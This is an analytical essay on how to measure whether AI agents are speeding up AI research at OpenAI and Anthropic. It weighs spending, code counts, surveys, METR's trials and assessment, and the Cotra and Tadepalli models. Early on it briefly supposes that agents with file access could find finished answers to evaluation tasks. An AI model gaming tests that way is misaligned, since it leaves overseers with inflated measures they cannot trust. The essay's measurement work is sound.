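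Anthropic's index is more sensitive to changes in what people allow AI to do. If a manager stops requiring engineers to approve each step of a routine job, the job can move from collaboration to AI-led that day, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down, though such an agreement would not make Claude less capable.

Every few months, a company could set aside a random sample of real tasks, including ones that staff would not normally delegate, and run both the old and the new model on all of them. Any difference in the results would then come from the models rather than from a change in which tasks staff delegate. The sample would need fresh tasks each time, because agents with access to the company's files might otherwise find the finished answers.

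## Measuring research results, not research activity

An agent can finish every task it gets and still add nothing to AI research. If a researcher asks for fifty variations on a training method and the agents test all fifty correctly, their success rate is 100 per cent, even if no variation makes the model better. A feedback loop needs results, meaning better methods and stronger models. Most figures that AI companies publish about their own research measure earlier steps in the process.

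Researchers turn inputs (such as money, chips and hours of agent time) into activity, mainly code and experiments, and some of that activity leads to results. Suppose a company spends four times as much on agents and gets twice as much code. Its supply of chips allows only 20 per cent more experiments, and because most of the extra experiments test weaker ideas, it finds only 5 per cent more improvements worth keeping. Someone who saw only the spending would badly overestimate how much the research had sped up.

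### From spending to experiments at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day by October, which is about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. The fourfold rise in the median in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they show how much AI the researchers use, not what it costs the company.

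Agent time has grown quickly too. Before June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and in October they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. The investor Tunguz compares this to paying for a second and third shift that scrap 50 per cent of their output, which engineers have to sort through in the morning. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much runtime as one that spends the night finding a better training method.

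Growth in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, is even harder to interpret. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role had a 13-fold increase over the same period, but presumably did not get 13 times as much done.

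Growth was slower at later stages of the research process. In a pseudonymous comment, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets the charts in OpenAI's November report as showing that agent use had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold. Experiments per researcher, which had reached a record in August, had almost levelled off.

| Stage | Figures from OpenAI | What could raise them without better results |
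|---|---|---|
| Money | Median of over $600 per researcher per day in mid-August, $2,400 in October | Wasteful agent runs, or a switch to dearer models |
| Agent time | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August; 5.7 per researcher per day in October | Failed attempts and repeated work |
| Code | About eight times as many lines per contributor | Wordier code, or programs nobody needed |
| Experiments | Record number per researcher in August, then little growth | More chips, or smaller experiments |
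| Models | Scores on the company's own capability index | Larger training runs, or training aimed at the benchmarks |

The plateau in experiments suggests that something other than writing code now limits the research. Computing power is an obvious candidate. OpenAI's September report describes it as a limit that may become more important as others ease, and warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the company's figures for code and experiments.

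But a team can learn more even if the number of experiments it runs stays flat. If it runs 100 experiments a month and bugs spoil 30, it learns from 70. If agents catch most of the bugs, so that only 5 of the 100 fail, it learns from 95, which is over a third more.

Agents seem to be helping researchers solve technical problems. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, one team stopped holding the sessions, and researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels. Technical problems probably delay experiments less than they used to, although the drop in requests doesn't show how many days of work this saves.

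Totals can also hide setbacks. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week Astra-class models were using 59 per cent fewer chips for reinforcement learning. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so total chip use barely changed.

### Starting from the finished model

OpenAI's November report lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, next to the OpenAI ECI, the company's capability index. Only the index measures the models themselves, and it can't show how much agents contributed to a higher score, since larger training runs also raise it.

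Another approach is to trace where a finished model's improvements came from. OpenAI interviewed some of its staff about this. According to The Rundown AI, they said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". If agents contributed none of the main ideas to one model and some of them to the next, that matters more than the rise in spending. A few recollections can't establish this, though, and it would help if the same staff traced every major improvement in each new model.

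OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. If the alternative was to have no agents at all, that means they valued six people with agents about as much as ten without, or each person about 1.7 times as much. The question was hypothetical, and people may still have been reluctant to give up colleagues, but 1.7 is far below the eightfold rise in code.

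### Turning code into labour uplift

In July 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how much research a given amount of extra code represents. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa wanted to know the labour uplift, which is how many times faster staff would have to work at everything without AI to match what they achieve with it.

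The uplift should be less than eight because researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to one another. Economists handle such mixtures with a production function, a formula for the output that a combination of inputs yields. Kwa starts with the simplest common one, called Cobb–Douglas:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code grows by a factor of M while other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. An eightfold rise in code is three doublings, each of which raises output by 41 per cent.

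Cobb–Douglas assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other work. In Kwa's examples of the extremes, code and other work could be like left and right shoes, where more code is useless without more of everything else, or like butter and margarine, where one can largely replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, rises as the two kinds of work become easier to swap. It is 0 for the shoes and 1 for Cobb–Douglas.

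A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, allows any value of σ. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift U and the rise in code M are

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

When code rises eightfold, the uplift U hardly depends on σ, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers who can code faster will spend less of their week coding. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding much faster, about 23-fold when σ is 0.5, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend most of the week coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the extra code. These effects almost cancel when M is near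 e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and got 2.33 to 2.66. Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disputed this. If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb–Douglas estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and kept it fixed for simplicity. If coding took up 30 per cent of researchers' time before AI, the uplift is 8^0.3, or 1.9. If it took up 70 per cent, the uplift is 4.3.

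### Why the extra code may be worth less

All of these estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line was before AI, but AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't, though the true factor could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.8 leaves about a 4.4-fold rise, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1.

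Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per contributor at Anthropic rose to 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones. A company could measure wordiness directly by asking an AI to shorten samples of old and new code as far as possible without changing what the code does.

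Some of the new code may also be of little use. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Nobody would have written these programs by hand. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and half of it is nearly worthless even after adjusting for that, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift falls to about 1.6.

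The calculation also assumes that researchers spend their time in the way that most advances their research. This assumption supports Kwa's conclusion that other work can't be a strict bottleneck. If it were, even infinitely fast coding would only let researchers spend the whole week on other work instead of half of it. They would do twice as much other work and need twice as much code, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much.

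The same evidence could support the opposite conclusion. Other work might be a strict bottleneck, and researchers might be writing a lot of code that doesn't help. They have reasons to write too much code, since coding with AI can be fun and managers can count code more easily than insight. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting lines of code.

### When code rises 45-fold

Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing gave a much larger figure. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. The table applies Kwa's formulas to both figures, again on the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time before AI.

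| σ | Uplift if code rises 8-fold | Uplift if code rises 45-fold | Speed-up in coding needed for 45-fold | Share of time spent coding at 45-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 550 times | 4% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 45 times | 50% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 23 times | 96% |

The first calculation was so stable because its figure happened to be close to e². The new figure, 45, is far from e², so the estimated uplift ranges from 3.7 to 12.2, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Data on how engineers divide their time would narrow the range.

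The two figures have different baselines and may count different groups of people. If they were comparable, code per person would have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, after growing about 1.4-fold in the quarter before. By the Cobb–Douglas formula, labour uplift would have risen from 2.8 to 6.7 in three months.

It seems more likely that the link between code and its value has weakened. Kwa's method estimates what code is worth from the time researchers are willing to spend on it. When people wrote or closely supervised every program, each thousand lines took hours they could have spent on something else, so they had a reason to skip programs of little value. An agent that writes and tests code overnight takes very little of anyone's time, so even an almost worthless program can seem worth requesting.

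### What "four times as productive" could mean

Some companies ask their staff how much AI helps. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median answer was a fourfold productivity gain, which the company included in its report on Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt found that this claim could mean several very different things in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

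Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week with AI, which writes 95 per cent of her code. She finishes work that would have taken her 50 hours by hand. She also gets a dashboard and some extra charts, which would have taken another 110 hours by hand but are worth only 5 hours of ordinary work to her. The table shows how her week would score on the measures that Greenblatt distinguishes.

| Measure | Question | Her week |
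|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | How much faster would she have to work without AI to achieve as much of value? | 55 / 40, or about 1.4 times |
| Extra staff | How many times more people like her, without AI, would be as useful? | More than 1.4 times |
| Speed-up on current work | How much longer would this exact week's work have taken by hand? | 160 / 40, or 4 times |
| Share done by AI | How much of the work did AI do? | 95% of the code |

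She could truthfully answer that AI makes her four times as fast, even though she achieves only 1.4 times as much. The extra-staff figure is higher than the uplift because adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, a researcher who works twice as fast can finish the series in half the time, but two researchers at normal speed can't.

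Greenblatt considered a fourfold labour uplift very unlikely. He estimated, with low confidence, an uplift of about 1.55 for staff as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought even a fourfold uplift would make overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. But if he had believed the uplift was fourfold, he would have cut his median estimate of the time until AI could take over coding at AI companies from four years to about 1.3.

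The survey's details could have settled much of the dispute, but Anthropic published almost none of them. Redwood Research asked for the exact question, how long people spent on it, and whether the company believed the answer. Redwood would also rather survey people who understand the different definitions than a random sample of staff. That would remove some of the confusion, but it can't ensure that people judge their own speed correctly. Greenblatt's 1.55 is also a judgement. Kwa's 2.5 relies on output data, but it uses that data in a model that makes many assumptions, and it covers a slightly later period. The true uplift at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 was probably between 1.3 and 3, a range too wide to show whether it was rising quickly.

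### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials can avoid much of this guesswork. In 2025 METR asked experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

The slowdown result is now out of date. The trial tested the tools of early 2025 on people who knew their code extremely well, and some of them had little practice with AI. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant today, because much of the evidence about how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies still comes from asking people. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic's staff overestimate AI's benefit by a similar amount, but it's a good reason not to take their answers at face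 value.

METR started a follow-up study with newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Such choices can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI saves 50 per cent of the time on half of them and 10 per cent on the rest. AI then saves 30 per cent overall, but if the developer withholds the tasks in the first half, the trial will show a saving of only 10 per cent. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested. That's a reasonable inference, but a refusal to work without AI shows only what developers expect. The developers of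 2025 expected a speed-up that they didn't get.

Developers also began to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand, and a developer with three agents starts three such tasks together and finishes them all after two hours. Each task took half an hour longer than by hand, so a trial that timed tasks separately would show that AI slowed the developer down, even though the developer finished in two hours what would have taken four and a half by hand.

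METR has since explored other methods, such as using software to analyse records of coding sessions and estimate how much time the agents saved. This doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But it has the same weakness as the fourfold claim if it counts the hours needed to build a dashboard by hand when nobody would have built it that way.

Benchmarks of AI research are another option that doesn't disrupt anyone's job. METR (2026) pointed out in July that most have no human results for comparison, or only scores for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. The problems also tend to be simpler than those at leading companies. An agent might greatly improve a small, neglected training program but fail to improve one that hundreds of experts have refined for years.

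### What a sound measure would need

To measure its research throughput, a company would first have to define what counts as a result. It might count every new method that cuts the compute needed to reach a given score by at least 1 per cent. The threshold would have to stay the same from year to year. Otherwise agents could split one improvement into five small ones, and the count would rise fivefold with no extra gain to the models.

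The company would also have to record its failures, including results that later proved wrong. OpenAI does this for the mathematics papers its models produce. Its public revision history, described by The Rundown AI, lists three manuscripts withdrawn on 7 October 2026 because of a sign error and fourteen others revised that day. A similar list for experiments would show how often apparent improvements to AI turn out to be mistakes and how much time staff spend finding them.

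Automatic checks alone would accept too much flawed work. When METR gave an AI agent some of the tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Someone other than the people or agents who proposed a new method should therefore rerun the experiment, preferably without knowing whether AI was involved.

Finally, the company would need a comparison without AI. Suppose two teams have equally skilled staff and the same number of chips, and only one of them may use agents. Their results after three months might look like this:

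| | Team with AI | Team without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 200 | 80 |
| Apparent improvements | 30 | 10 |
| Improvements confirmed by an independent rerun | 12 | 8 |

The team with AI tested 2.5 times as many ideas and reported three times as many improvements, but had only 1.5 times as many improvements confirmed. A difference of 12 to 8 confirmed improvements could easily be luck, so a real study would need many teams. It should randomly assign whole teams to work with or without AI for weeks at a time, so that nobody can keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of the study, and so that the results fully include work done by several agents at once.

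Few companies would want to take AI away from some of their best researchers for three months, and the comparison wouldn't be entirely fair. By late 2026 these researchers were out of the habit of coding by hand, and agents had written much of the code they would have to work on. They would probably do worse than a team that had never used AI, which would make AI seem more helpful than it is. Giving the comparison team last year's agents instead of none would be less disruptive and fairer. This can't measure the total uplift, but by repeating it every year with the same standard for results, the company could see whether each new generation of agents added more to research than the one before.

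## Finding the cause of an acceleration

Without such a comparison, researchers have to infer the cause from a company's finished models. If the models begin to improve twice as fast, the reason may be the company's AI agents, but it could also be larger training runs, more research compute, more staff or one good discovery, none of which requires AI to improve AI.

A model's effective compute is the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the company's compute multipliers, which are algorithmic improvements that have the same effect as extra chips. If a company's training compute and compute multipliers each grow fourfold a year, its effective compute grows 16-fold. To progress twice as fast, the company has to fit two years' growth into one, a 256-fold increase. It could keep improving its algorithms at the same rate and grow training compute 64-fold a year. Or it could keep growing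 training compute fourfold and find multipliers three times as fast, so that they grow 64-fold (4 × 4 × 4) instead. Someone who tested only the finished models couldn't tell which it had done.

Multipliers can also arrive faster for ordinary reasons. A company that hires more researchers gets more ideas, and giving them more chips lets them test more of those ideas. Occasionally somebody finds a method that makes a lot of further work possible, such as reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with the acceleration of 2024.

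It is also hard to separate the effects of bigger training runs from those of better research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and from a few changes that help more at larger scale. Suppose a company discovers a design that saves half the compute in a small training run and nine-tenths in a very large one. While the company's runs are small, the design makes training twice as efficient. As the runs grow, the gain rises to tenfold, even if the company discovers nothing else.

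### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public attempt to separate these causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

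METR's team held about fifteen interviews. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR says it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the main stages of training and the compute each used, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica says the team also saw staffing data and employee surveys. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance.

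Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which has one slope for scores before October 2025 and another for scores since.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
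|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The AECI's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so the newest scores depend on a shrinking number of tasks that the models still fail.

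METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would inflate the rivals' scores by comparison and make 1.4 too low. Anthropic's public models trailed the leaders in 2025 and caught up in 2026, which seems to me to favour the first explanation slightly. METR also lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high.

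The unreleased models are the most important addition to the public record. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. That argument is much harder to make when the later internal models are included. They raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and make a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

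### METR's view of the causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. This also makes it less likely that one unusually large training run explains the whole episode, although that had been a good explanation of Mythos Preview in the spring.

The other causes are harder to separate. METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

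The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI raised it from 1.06 to 1.3, which few people would call dramatic.

According to METR, the pace has stayed high but the reasons for it have changed. This could happen if the first boost was temporary. For example, a burst of hiring speeds up research for a while, but the researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and the pace gradually falls unless something else raises it. Or the pace may have kept rising through the year, say from 1.4 times the old rate to 2.4 times, which a single straight line would average to about 1.9. The published evidence also can't rule out that whatever started the acceleration in late 2025 is still causing most of it.

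The interviews do suggest how AI could have taken over as the cause of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, staff now try far more ideas. This is a real speed-up of research, but people still choose the ideas. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

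METR also looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration and found no obvious one for the next year. It could still have missed one, because bottlenecks often show up only when a process reaches them. Readers also can't judge how thoroughly METR looked, because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

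Outsiders can compare METR's finding of a doubled pace with the AECI results and with public scores. They have almost no way to check the 80 per cent figure, because METR's reasons for it are redacted. Full publication might not settle the matter either. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

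Some facts about METR's process also affect how far to trust the result. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. But according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its expectations are unlikely to have biased it toward finding one.

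### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubled pace implies an enormous effect on the researchers, though it may not sound like much for a company whose staff use agents all day. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

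Cotra first assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so all the extra progress has to come from compute multipliers. These must arrive more than twice as fast, as in the example of the company that needed them three times as fast. The exact factor depends on how much of normal progress comes from software. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough estimates imply that about 60 per cent does, so multipliers would have to arrive about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

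Finding multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra's second assumption is that the two matter equally and that research compute has not grown faster than before. In the simplest model of this kind, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so four times the labour doubles the pace. To find multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast, Anthropic would need a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

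The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose research effort has to double every year to keep multipliers coming at the old pace, and hiring and new chips provide this doubling. If multipliers now arrive twice as fast, the company gets through two years' worth of ideas in one, so effort has to quadruple each year. AI has to supply the extra factor of two. After six months, the gap is a factor of 1.4 in effort. Closing it with labour alone requires doubling labour, because effort grows with the square root of labour. An uplift of 4 at the start would therefore have to become 8 to maintain the faster pace. Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate an uplift of perhaps 10 for October 2026, but calls the figure very uncertain.

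Cotra points out that this fits Anthropic staff's estimate that internal models make them about 12 times faster. I wouldn't put much weight on the match. The estimate comes from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. As with the fourfold claim in the spring, staff could honestly answer 12 even if the labour uplift were much lower.

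The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point. The table repeats Cotra's first two steps for different values of the overall acceleration, with software providing 60 per cent of normal progress.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of compute multipliers | Labour uplift needed if AI caused all of it | Labour uplift needed if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 | 2.0 |
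| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 | 13 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore implies an uplift of about 2 to 19, even before the third step. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter of 2026, based on counts of code, was an uplift of about 2.5. That fits an overall pace of 1.4 very well, but it could fit a pace of 1.9 only if the uplift more than doubled by the autumn or if something besides labour was also speeding up the research.

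### Tadepalli's reply

Faster growth in research compute could cause an acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 28 November 2026) questions the assumption that research compute kept growing as before. Researchers who suddenly have many more experiments ready to run will want more chips, and a company that wants faster progress has good reason to provide them.

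Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, whose definition of labour uplift in his post for Redwood Research has the same meaning here:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, "progress" means the pace at which a company finds compute multipliers, and "compute" means research compute. Each equals 1 when it is on its old trend, so a compute value of 2.5 means the company has 2.5 times as much research compute as it would have had if growth had continued at the usual rate.

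An overall pace of 1.9 requires a 2.5-fold speed-up. If compute stays at 1, labour has to rise to 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. If labour and compute rise equally, each only has to reach 2.5, because their exponents add up to 1. Labour then contributes a factor of 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, and compute contributes 2.5^0.45, or 1.51. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and compute for 45 per cent.

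Labour and compute should rise by the same factor because faster researchers make chips more valuable. If labour has grown to 2.5 times its starting level and compute hasn't grown, an extra chip adds 66 per cent more progress than before. A company that had been buying research chips until the last one was barely worth its price would now buy more. Each purchase lowers the value of the next chip, and that value returns to its old level when compute has also grown to 2.5 times its starting level. The same is true of other formulas in which doubling both inputs doubles progress. Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on the particular equation.

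| | Only labour rises | Labour and research compute rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Research compute, compared with its old trend | 1 | 2.5 |
| Pace of multipliers with AI, if research compute went back to its old trend | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| Pace of multipliers without AI, if research compute stayed where it is | 1 | 1.51 |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports the result of applying this split to METR's figure. AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 to 44 per cent, 36 per cent is attributed to research compute, and the other 20 per cent remains unexplained.

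METR's assessment doesn't obviously contradict this. Its confident finding is about training compute, not the compute researchers use for experiments. It also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can simply add more. But if experiments don't need much more compute, labour should have a larger exponent than 0.55, and AI should get more of the credit. One of METR's interviewees supports Tadepalli on this point, saying that their work was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

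### How much research compute could have grown

The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that each extra chip costs the same as the last, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. To get more chips for research quickly, a company has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from training and from paying customers. For AI's share to get back to 80 per cent, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. The company would then make less than a third of the adjustment Tadepalli expects, measured on a log scale.

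Anthropic may have faced such a steep price. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd doubted that the company had enough compute to serve all the demand in early 2026, when its revenue was growing fastest. Every chip it gave to research then cost it some revenue. Tadepalli replies that leading AI companies surely think about how to divide their compute all the time, so a company would be unlikely to have so much of the adjustment left to make after a full year.

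Spending figures give a rough idea of how much research compute could have grown. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year along with total compute, it would have had to grow tenfold in one year to reach 2.5 times its old trend. If the total still grew fourfold, research would have needed 2.5 times its former share of the chips, for example going from 20 to 50 per cent.

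That is a big shift to make while customer demand is booming. A smaller one seems easier to believe and would still be consistent with METR's figure. If research compute rose to 1.5 times its old trend, which would require its share to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, labour would have to reach about 3.8 to produce the 2.5-fold speed-up. Labour would then account for 80 per cent of the speed-up. These calculations use total spending, which includes infrastructure, and a growth rate averaged over several years, so they can't establish what Anthropic did in the past year.

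Other objections weaken Tadepalli's argument less. One is that labour's exponent could be much larger than 0.55, but Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

Labour and compute may also not substitute for each other as easily as the formula assumes, which would support Tadepalli's case. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, even unlimited labour could make research only 2.2 times as fast while compute stayed on its old trend. Cotra's uplift of 10 therefore could not produce a 2.5-fold speed-up without extra compute.

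### Who should get the credit

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers so many more experiments to run, then without AI it would have had neither the uplift nor the chips, so one could attribute the whole speed-up to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. If so, the 80 per cent and the 44 per cent measure different things.

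Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for detecting a software intelligence explosion, because it leaves out the gains from extra chips. Suppose labour and research compute both rose to 2.5. If research compute then returned to its old trend, multipliers would arrive 1.66 times as fast as before AI's help, and overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. If the company stopped adding chips, progress would be slower still. An observer who credited the whole acceleration to AI would greatly overestimate what AI could do without new chips. METR's way of counting suits an explosion that includes chip production, since the extra chips are then part of the loop.

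Tadepalli argues that the case for regulations limiting research compute is stronger if compute contributes a lot to AI progress. If progress came almost entirely from labour, the same limits would slow it much less.

### The figures that would decide it

The most useful missing figure is how much of its compute Anthropic has used for experiments in each month since early 2025. In September, Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, and gave a snapshot of its own division. A monthly series could show a change that one snapshot can't, if it separated experiments from final training runs and from serving customers. If research compute were still on its old trend, that would support Cotra's assumption, while 2.5 times the trend would support Tadepalli's. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped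 the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

A better measure of labour uplift would also help identify the cause. In these models, a 2.5-fold speed-up requires a labour uplift of at least 5 if research compute stayed on its old trend, but only 2.5 if compute and labour rose together. Even an imprecise measurement could distinguish these cases if it were based on research results rather than emoji votes.

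The exponent of 0.45 is an assumption, so it would also help to know how much compute matters for research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes wild disagreement among experts about whether a shortage of compute would block the feedback loop. A company could estimate the exponent by giving randomly chosen teams twice their usual number of chips for three months, without changing their agents. Those teams should find about 37 per cent more improvements than the others if the exponent is 0.45, but only about 7 per cent more if it is 0.1, a difference that would be hard to tell from luck.

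AI companies may already have data on how the pace of research changes when researchers have fewer chips. When a large training run takes half of the researchers' chips for several weeks, the rate of new improvements should fall by about 27 per cent under Tadepalli's formula, and by much less if improvements depend almost entirely on labour. Comparing those weeks with ordinary ones would cost almost nothing, though it would be less reliable than a randomised trial because companies choose when to start their training runs.

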